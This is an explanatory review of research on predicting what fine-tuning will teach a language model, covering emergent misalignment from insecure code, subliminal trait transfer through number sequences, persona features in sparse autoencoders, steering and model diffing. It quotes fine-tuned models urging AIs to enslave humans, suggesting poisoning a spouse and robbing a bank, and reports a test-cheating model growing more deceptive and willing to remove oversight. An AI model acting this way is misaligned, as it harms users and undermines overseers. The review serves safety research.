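# Predicting what fine-tuning will teach a language model from the features its training data activates

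## The forecasting problem and the tools it uses

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand answered questions about tax law, to give it a skill or a manner of answering. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also change the model's behaviour on subjects the dataset never covers, and people who read the dataset beforehand often fail to predict the change. Several research groups have therefore tried to forecast such changes using the model's internal features. Before fine-tuning, they run the training data through the model, record which features it activates, and use that record to predict what the model will learn.

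### The insecure-code experiment

Much of this work starts from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues at the research nonprofit Truthful AI published in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the group assembled 6,000 examples, each pairing a request such as "Write a function that copies a file" with code that contained a security vulnerability. The dataset did not label the code as insecure. The group then fine-tuned several models on these examples, including GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT.

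The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on a small set of selected questions, and 5.9% on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. The lower figure is the fairer estimate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the group fixed the 48 questions of the larger set in advance, but picked the eight questions behind the 20% afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The group named the effect emergent misalignment.

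Two control datasets narrow down the cause. The original paper, *Emergent misalignment*, found no broad change after training on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) took these results as its starting point. The educational control suggests that the broad change depends on examples in which an assistant slips a vulnerability into the work of a user who did not ask for one, since vulnerable code alone did not produce it.

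In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison in four model families. They asked each model the eight selected questions 30 times and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
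| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Both Qwen models' scores drop somewhat even after fine-tuning on secure code, so part of the drop after insecure code comes from fine-tuning itself. This is why Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure version does significantly worse than its secure version. By that standard, only two of the 12 open-weight models they tested showed the effect in both training runs, and each of those two had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect can also appear late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the 12, had picked up at least 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40, but it showed no significant misalignment at that point and did by the end of training.

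A careful reader of the 6,000 Python examples who noticed the vulnerabilities would have predicted more vulnerable code, but would have had little reason to predict anything broader. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, attributes the difficulty to the mismatch between the words people use for the task ("producing insecure code") and the words they need for the result ("being generally evil"). The replications also show that the same text misaligns one model and leaves another almost unchanged, and that it can leave a single model aligned at step 8 and misaligned at step 40. The text alone can't distinguish these cases, so a forecast also has to use information about the model.

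### Preferences hidden in numbers

A reader can see that something is wrong with insecure code. In a 2025 study of what they called subliminal learning, Alex Cloud and colleagues used training data without even that clue. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by telling it that it loves owls, and had it produce unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same starting model, on what remained. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often. In a typical example, which *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reproduces, the prompt was to continue 998, 799 and 388 with 30 random three-digit numbers, and the answer begins 345, 210, 789.

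In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained each student on 10,000 filtered sequences from a teacher with a trait, and a control student on sequences from a teacher without it. When the teacher's instruction favoured Donald Trump, the student built on Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences. Its AUC was 0.53, meaning that it would correctly rank a pair of sequences, one of each kind, 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

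The effect is real but inconsistent. Ministral 8B showed almost none, and Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on number sequences from teachers that preferred those animals. *Subliminal Steering* found meaningful transfer from instructed teachers in only one of four models. Ordinary prose can also transmit a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on paraphrases of unrelated text chose the dolphin 53.1% of the time if the paraphrasing model preferred dolphins and 34.0% if it was neutral. For owls, the difference was within chance.

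In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary research note, Long and Paulo (2026) shifted a model's favourite animal without using a teacher model. They trained models on uniformly random numbers and excluded selected numbers from the training signal. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs of the same recipe that differed only in random seed or data order. If that holds up, the hidden preference depends on how a particular network processes particular numbers, so a reader could not decode it from the numbers alone.

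Data with a plain and harmless meaning can also mislead a reader about what it will teach a model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) summarises *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) as showing that training on outdated bird taxonomy can shift the identity a model adopts. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers to economics questions. Right-leaning answers moved the model rightward on criminal justice and the environment, and left-leaning answers moved it leftward, although the data mentioned neither subject.

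*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem as estimating how often a trained model will show an unintended behaviour, given the training set and the model before training. In one case, after training on 8,747 examples with no visible link to Ronald Reagan, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4% of the time, up from 9.4%. Neither human annotators nor language models that read such data could identify the risk.

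### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model computes its output using weights, which are numbers learned in training. In ordinary, or supervised, fine-tuning, each example has a prompt and a target response. For the file-copying request, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to each token of the target code.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many of the experiments here use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. For example, if a matrix W has 1,152 rows and 1,152 columns, or about 1.33 million numbers, LoRA replaces it with W + BA (up to a constant factor), where B has 1,152 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 1,152 columns. Training adjusts only the 18,432 numbers in B and A, about 1.4% as many as in W. This adapter has rank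 8, which limits the correction to eight independent patterns of change. Van der Weijden and colleagues used rank 8, and Schreiber and Goldstein used rank 32.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses preference pairs instead of single target responses. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem. The chosen response points out a weak second verse, and the rejected response calls the poem a masterpiece. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out the ideal result of this kind of training for a prompt x and a response y:

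new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here r is the reward that the preferences imply and β is the strength of the penalty. If the frank response starts at 2% and the flattering one at 4%, the odds of frank to flattering are 1 to 2. If the frank response's reward is one unit higher and β = 0.5, those odds are multiplied by e², about 7.4, and become about 3.7 to 1. A response with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula only reweights what the model could already produce.

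### Looking inside: activations, directions, features and steering

As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examines, each activation has 1,152 numbers. The model has 26 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 260 activations.

One can treat an activation as a point in space and compute its projection on a given direction, which is how far it extends along that direction. For example, the two-number activation (3, 4) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8), while (−4, 3) has a projection of 0. To find a direction for a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, researchers average the activations over many sycophantic responses and subtract the average over many candid ones.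 The result is called a trait direction, or persona vector.

That recipe works only for a trait someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations, without needing a list of traits. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as closely as it can by adding up the corresponding directions, each multiplied by its strength. For a line of the file-copying code, an SAE might give 4.1 × "Python" + 2.3 × "file handling" + 0.9 × "careless shortcut" (an invented example). The SAE that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained on GPT-4o has 2.1 million directions. People or language models name each feature after training by looking at the texts on which it is most active and guessing what those texts share, so the name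 is an interpretation and can be wrong.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4), for example, gives (4.2, 5.6) and raises the projection from 5 to 7. If steering along a sarcasm feature makes a model's answers more sarcastic, as it should, then the feature helps cause sarcasm rather than merely accompanying it. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, so the OpenAI group chose strengths that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%.

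### The central hypothesis

Forecasts from activations assume that fine-tuning mostly strengthens features the model already has, so the features active on the training data indicate which ones will grow. The OpenAI group offers an explanation of emergent misalignment along these lines. Pretraining text contains many kinds of characters, some of them malicious, and the model may learn to imitate them all. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so strengthening the features for such a character (the group found one it calls the "toxic persona" feature) makes the insecure code in the training data more probable, but it also makes the character's other behavior more likely.

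A toy model in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) makes it possible to see when the idea should hold. Each context activates exactly one feature, the features stand at right angles to one another, and fine-tuning changes only the readout, the matrix that turns features into scores for the next token. After one small step of training, the scores attached to feature j change by

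Δz_j = η · c · π_j · (q_j − p_j)

where η is the step size, c the squared length of the feature's vector, π_j the share of training examples on which the feature is active, q_j the next-token frequencies in those examples, and p_j the model's current predictions. If a feature never appears in the data, π_j is zero and nothing attached to it changes. So far the hypothesis holds. But the last factor matters just as much. A "Python" feature is active on nearly every example of insecure code, yet the model already predicts ordinary Python well, so q_j and p_j almost agree and the feature gets little push. A method that counts only how active each feature is will tend to overrate what the model already does.

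The formula also suggests how training on a narrow task can affect other behavior. If two features are not at right angles, training on one changes the scores attached to the other in proportion to their overlap. Training on code can then change an answer about marriage, but only to the extent that the two prompts produce overlapping activations. Real fine-tuning can also alter the features themselves, which the toy model treats as fixed.

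In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested a related idea on facts. They took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is on, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the answer off the model's activations. They then gave each answer an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the models on some of the places (Paris, crab) without stating the rule, and checked whether the models gave the right label for others (Munich).

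They report the match between the two measurements as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. It measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, whether or not the predicted amounts are right. R² measures how much of the variation in the outcomes a prediction accounts for, with 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

Across 70 relations in each of 11 models, the earlier measurement correlated with what the models later generalised at r = 0.87 to 0.92, so a linear fit would explain roughly 76% to 85% of the variation. Models' recall of the original facts predicted generalisation less well. This is good evidence that the structure present before training shapes what training adds, though it concerns facts, not character. Evidence from subliminal learning supports this too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on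 a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, a skill it already had in weak form.

The main reason for doubt comes from Costa and Vicente, who had models fill in a questionnaire on moral views while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings in 73% of its answers, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer directions than before. They conclude that the training moves the model toward a darker character and also partly weakens its ability to keep characters distinct. That damage does not consist of any feature growing stronger, so a list of the features active on the training data would not predict it.

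### Four questions to ask of any method

Methods for identifying what fine-tuning teaches a model differ in whether they work before, during or after training. Model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning, can explain a change very well, but only after someone has paid for the training and the model has changed. Signals measured during training leave time to stop it. Even a method that never uses the trained model is only partly a forecast if its designers chose its settings after seeing how the training turned out.

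The tools also differ in whether someone must name the behaviour in advance. A sycophancy direction can help predict sycophancy but little else. Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment by accident. They first asked the insecure-code model for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give, and saw the malicious answers only when they moved on to innocuous questions. A developer listing traits to check could easily have omitted the relevant one. Using an SAE doesn't require such a list, but someone must then decide which of perhaps millions of features to examine.

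A method can predict a change in features or a change in behaviour, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The OpenAI group saw the toxic persona feature become more active in models trained on data that was only 5% bad, though those models scored 0% on its misalignment test. That result is an early warning if misalignment appears with more bad data or different questions, and a false alarm if it doesn't. In this case, misalignment did appear as the share of bad data rose.

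Finally, whether a forecast of misalignment looks correct can depend on how closely the test prompts resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When they asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which recalls the training data, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The educational dataset, which had looked safe in the original experiment, produced significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts included cues from its training prompts.

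## Which features change when narrow training makes a model broadly misaligned

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning to find out how bad training data changes its answers to unrelated questions. Besides using insecure code, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For instance, after training on bad car advice, its first suggestion for making money quickly was to rob a bank. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

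### From 2.1 million features to ten

The group trained its SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained as an assistant. They chose the base model because they expected the features that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. The SAE represents each token with 64 of its 2.1 million features.

They then ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, such as "hey I feel bored". For each feature i they computed

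Δ_i = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

with the averages taken over all tokens except those of the system message. If a feature's average strength goes from 0.2 to 1.7, its Δ is 1.5. The subtraction assumes that the feature still means the same thing after training.

Next, they averaged Δ over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and took the 1,000 features with the highest averages as candidates. A large increase doesn't show that a feature affects behaviour, so they steered GPT-4o with each candidate at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then tested each of those 40 at 15 strengths and selected the ten that most strongly control misalignment.

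The table gives each feature's rank by how much it increased on the 44 test prompts, and its rank when the group repeated the comparison on the fine-tuning data.

| Feature | Rank on test prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
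| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

### What the features do

In pretraining text, the toxic persona feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without limits. Its peak activation distinguishes these from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The sarcasm features respond to long passages of deliberately terrible advice, satirical reported speech, and sarcastic remarks by fictional characters.

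Steering in both directions is the evidence that these features cause misalignment. When the group added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. For example, when offered a wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the same direction from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

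The features also have different effects. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while the sarcasm/satire feature caused factual errors. The fine-tuned models partly followed this pattern. Those trained on obviously wrong advice had a more active "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice.

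Some features matter because they become weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features that decreased most in the same comparison. The feature that decreased most is normally active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns, and on explanatory web pages that read like ChatGPT. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. But suppressing such features in the original GPT-4o did little to misalign it. Unlike the toxic persona feature, which drives misalignment, these features seem to protect against it.

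### A large increase is a poor guide to a feature's effect

Nine features rose more than the toxic persona feature, but none of them was among the final ten. The same mismatch appears in smaller models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice with models trained on good advice from the same field, to cancel out changes due to the subject alone. In all four open-weight models tested, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. But most of the 200 features that rose most had no apparent connection with alignment.

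Vetter and colleagues chose 126 candidate features by reading their descriptions, and steering with 25 of them produced coherent misalignment. How much a feature's activation had risen did not correlate with how well it steered, and the descriptions were a better guide. In three of the models, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, at the steering strength that gave the most misalignment while answers stayed coherent. Features picked at random from the same top 200 did so 0.2% of the time or less. One jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B reached 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning itself.

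Arditi and Chen (2025) switched off ten such features in each of two models in an earlier partial replication, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*. Misalignment fell considerably but did not disappear. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ten features had also become more active after training on good advice, though by less, so comparing the misaligned model only with the original would overstate how much of the increase came from the bad data.

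Two of the OpenAI researchers later changed how they select features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, note that a ranking by increase can miss the features that matter most for a behaviour. Their alternative estimates how much a feature contributed to one particular answer:

contribution of feature i ≈ −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i)

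Here d_i is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The loss is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. Suppose moving one unit along d_i lowers the loss by 0.5, and the activation is two units above average in that direction. The feature's contribution is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, so resetting the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 1.

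They computed this for 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information, and ranked features by the difference within pairs. The top 100 features in this ranking included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 ranked by increase. The strongest, which they call the "provocative" feature, raised misalignment by 53% in a separate, aligned model. It was also the strongest at making a model inappropriately validate users' beliefs. The feature that best steers misalignment need not resemble a malicious character, since the texts that activate this one most are heated political arguments.

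### Early warnings

After finding the toxic persona feature, Wang and colleagues tested whether it could detect misaligned models. Across the advice and code datasets, the increase in the feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, and activations on a single test prompt were enough to tell them apart accurately. The result somewhat overstates how well the feature detects misalignment, because the group had used nine of those misaligned models to find it.

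Models trained on other kinds of data are a harder test for the toxic persona feature. The group fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, such as altering the tests that check the code. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature became more active. Further tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety oversight, which the main test had missed.

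After fine-tuning on human-written data, including ordinary Python functions, GPT-4o gave some harmful answers mixed with incoherent ones. One answer suggested putting out burning oil with flour. But the toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive. The researchers think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, and they may be right, but a developer who monitored only this feature would have missed the harmful answers.

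The feature rose when 5% of the training data was bad, but the model's behaviour became misaligned only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The sarcasm features were less useful as an early sign of misalignment.

All of these tests used prompts chosen to bring out misalignment, which a developer facing an unknown problem would not have. So the group repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. As the table shows, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but the other six features ranked much lower. A developer would have to study 73 features to reach all four in the top 100, and would have to recognise them as important without a misalignment test to measure the effect of steering them.

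Every measurement so far in this section requires an already fine-tuned model. Even the ranking on the fine-tuning data compares activations on that data before and after training. These measurements can therefore give early warning of misalignment, but they cannot forecast it before fine-tuning. Some internal signals are unreliable even as warnings. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn in the direction of a model's LoRA weights to the onset of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice and found that such turns did not consistently track the model's behaviour.

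An experiment in the OpenAI paper's appendix comes closer to a forecast. Without fine-tuning the original GPT-4o, the researchers steered it with the toxic persona feature and measured its loss on each dataset. Steering lowered the loss on all the incorrect-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the correct ones. The researchers used this change in loss to predict whether the advice was correct. The predictions scored 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 prompts, where 1 means that every incorrect item ranks above every correct one.

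Anyone who already knows the feature could run this check on a new dataset before training. But finding the feature took a round of fine-tuning, and the check has only been shown to work on the kinds of data used to find it. The check also predicted only whether the advice was wrong, which a knowledgeable reader could often judge, and not how misaligned a model would become.

### The persona explanation

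The loss experiment supports the group's explanation of emergent misalignment, which is that training on bad data strengthens a malicious character the model learned in pretraining. Steering the model toward such a character made the bad advice more probable, which means it lowered the loss on that advice. Training also lowers this loss, so it would move the model toward the same character.

A rough calculation shows how few examples this might take. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1% to a malicious character and 99% to the usual assistant, and the malicious character is 20 times as likely to write a given piece of insecure code. If the model updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule, one example would change the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, and a second would make them 400:99, or about 4:1. The numbers are invented, and gradient training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it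 shifts the odds in the same direction. The calculation also fits the educational control in the original experiment. When a user asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful assistant is about as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the odds barely change.

Reasoning models provide further evidence, because they write out their thinking before they answer. The group used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. In their reasoning, the trained models sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to characters from well-known jailbreaks. A reward is a single number per answer and could not have specified such a character, so the model had probably already learned it before this training.

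Still, the explanation that the model adopts a bad character is probably too simple. Costa and Vicente found that individual characters became unstable, in addition to the weakened distinctions between characters described earlier. They had GPT-4o answer each of 3,000 combinations of question and role ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, the ten ratings differed by at least four points for 109 combinations, compared with 2 combinations after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning. If the model had simply adopted a consistent villainous character, its ratings should not vary this much.

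### The geometric account

Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry*, explain the effect by the angles between features. Superposition means that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. The SAE that Vetter and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 times as many features as an activation has numbers, so the features cannot all be at right angles to one another. As in the toy model described earlier, training on one feature then spills over to those that overlap with it:

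change in projection on feature j = s × cos θ

where s is how far training shifts activations along feature i, and θ is the angle between the two directions. If feature i points along (1, 0) and a toxic feature along (0.6, 0.8), a shift of 2 along the first raises the projection on the toxic feature by 1.2, even if nothing toxic appeared in the data.

According to Vetter and colleagues' summary of the result, fine-tuning data tends to cause emergent misalignment when its SAE features lie close to toxic ones, and Minegishi and colleagues use this closeness to filter training data. Closeness is an attractive basis for a forecast because a developer can measure the data's features and the angles between features before training, although someone still has to decide which features count as toxic.

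Under the persona explanation, the toxic feature grows because it makes the training data more probable. Under the geometric account, it can also grow as a by-product when training strengthens a neighbouring feature that makes the data more probable. OpenAI's loss experiment is evidence for the persona explanation but isn't conclusive, because adding the toxic direction also raises the projection on every feature that overlaps with it.

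A model's activations before fine-tuning predict which questions it will answer badly once it is misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this using training prompts and 822 test prompts. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the models' activations on both sets and measured each test prompt's distance from the centre of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models and had GPT-5.4 score how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers to prompts nearer the centre were scored as more evil, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The models' scores before fine-tuning showed almost no such pattern.

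The distances come entirely from the original model, but two choices make the correlation look stronger than a forecaster could expect. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer with the best correlation. The distances also don't measure whether a dataset is harmful. They are calculated from the prompts alone, so good and bad medical answers to the same questions would give identical distances.

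*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker relationship of the same kind. A model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards. The researchers needed alignment scores from models they had already fine-tuned to fit this relationship.

Li and colleagues take their results as evidence against the persona explanation. When they told a model in its prompt to be evil, its answers showed no trend with distance. They also found that the directions associated with misalignment differ between datasets. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), while those from medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. These results are good evidence against a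 single mechanism that makes a model evil in every context. They are weaker evidence against persona features, because fine-tuning could strengthen such a feature most on prompts that resemble the training data, whereas an instruction to be evil applies equally to every prompt.

### Diffing without the training data

An outside auditor often has a company's modified model but not the data behind it. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) introduces a diffing method for this situation. MNEME compares how the original and modified models process general text, such as web pages or chat logs, and infers from the differences which abilities or behaviours have changed. Because it needs the modified model, it detects side effects that have already happened, although the paper's subtitle uses the word "predicting".

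MNEME uses a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary of features for both the original and modified models. Its encoder turns the two models' activations on the same text into a single list of feature strengths, and a separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activations from the list. Each feature therefore has one direction per model, and the lengths of the two directions can show whether the feature has grown or shrunk. If a chemistry feature has length 1.0 in the original model and 0.3 in the modified one, the modified model uses it less. A language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it most, and a further step shortens the description to a topic such as "chemistry".

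The "up to 95%" accuracy in the paper's abstract comes mainly from a test on unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge. Kassem and colleagues made three models forget hazardous material, chiefly in biology, and used MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, to see what else had suffered. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, accuracy in college chemistry fell from 45% to 39%. They defined MNEME's accuracy as

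accuracy = degraded subjects that MNEME named ÷ all degraded subjects

This quantity is usually called recall, and it doesn't penalize false alarms. If 20 subjects got worse and MNEME named 19 of them along with 15 that had not, it would score 95%. Naming all 57 subjects would score 100%. Random guessing scored 47%. The paper reports 96%, 98% and 92% for the three models, though its chart shows 88% for the model listed at 98% in the text. It gives no count of false alarms for any of these results.

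The results for emergent misalignment are lower and harder to interpret. The group fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro which feature descriptions matched misaligned behaviour. The results table reports that 68.2% of the matching features had grown stronger, but the introduction reports 50%. Gemini matched the features using the test prompts or the model's own bad answers, so the score doesn't show that MNEME would have alerted someone who had not yet seen the misalignment.

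Kassem and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to guess the side effects from the subject of the fine-tuning, without looking inside either model. For insecure code, GPT-4o scored 27.9%, far below MNEME. For Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset that can weaken a model's safety training, GPT-4o scored 94.1% and MNEME scored 92.9%.

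## How stable features are during fine-tuning

OpenAI's researchers could check what their SAE showed against models they had already fine-tuned. Someone predicting the effects of fine-tuning has only the original model, and must assume that a direction measured there will represent the same trait after training. Fine-tuning could break this assumption by rotating the direction that represents the trait or by making the same text activate different features. It could also leave the features unchanged but alter how later layers use them to produce an answer.

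### Trait directions survive long training

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for trait directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so to find the evil direction they described a character called Alex as malicious or as kind, then had the model continue a sentence about, for example, Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. They kept the continuations that GPT-4.1-mini scored as coherent and in character, and calculated the direction from those.

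This method yielded working directions after just 0.22% of pretraining. These early directions still strengthened the matching traits when added to the finished chat model, which had since gone through the rest of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. However, DPO reduced the effect of the evil and sycophantic directions. The early directions worked even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, an angle of roughly 73 degrees.

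Steering is a weak test of stability, though. The group also extracted evil directions using dialogues and short stories. The directions from the three methods had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each made the model more evil. Many overlapping directions can evidently raise the same trait, so a direction can change considerably and still steer the model. One exception was Apertus-8B, the second model they tested, where evil directions extracted before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat version.

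A forecaster would extract a direction just before fine-tuning, so the direction would have far less time to turn. But a forecaster uses the direction to measure text, and successful steering does not show that the measurements stay accurate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested measurement directly. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads activations, to separate harmful requests from safe ones that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model trained from the same base. The direction from safe to harmful requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

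Geometry explains most of this. Suppose harmful and safe requests lie 10 units apart and training turns that separation by 35 degrees. Along the old direction, they are still 10 × cos 35° = 8.2 units apart. The old probe can rank the requests almost as well as before, but the gap it measures is 18% smaller. The reasoning models kept more of the separation than this calculation predicts, between 88% and 98%. After a turn of this size, a forecast that ranks datasets should therefore still work, but a forecast of how far a trait will move could be noticeably off.

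Both of these studies concern broad training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closer to narrow fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf then derived a small set of directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

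Removing the same directions only after fine-tuning eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. So the directions found beforehand seem essential while misalignment forms, but may account for only part of it later. A forecaster who tracked only these directions might predict the misalignment but misjudge its size. The experiment covers one model. Removing the directions also stopped that model from learning the bad advice itself, which is a serious weakness because Nadaf may have taken away its ability to represent any bad adviser.

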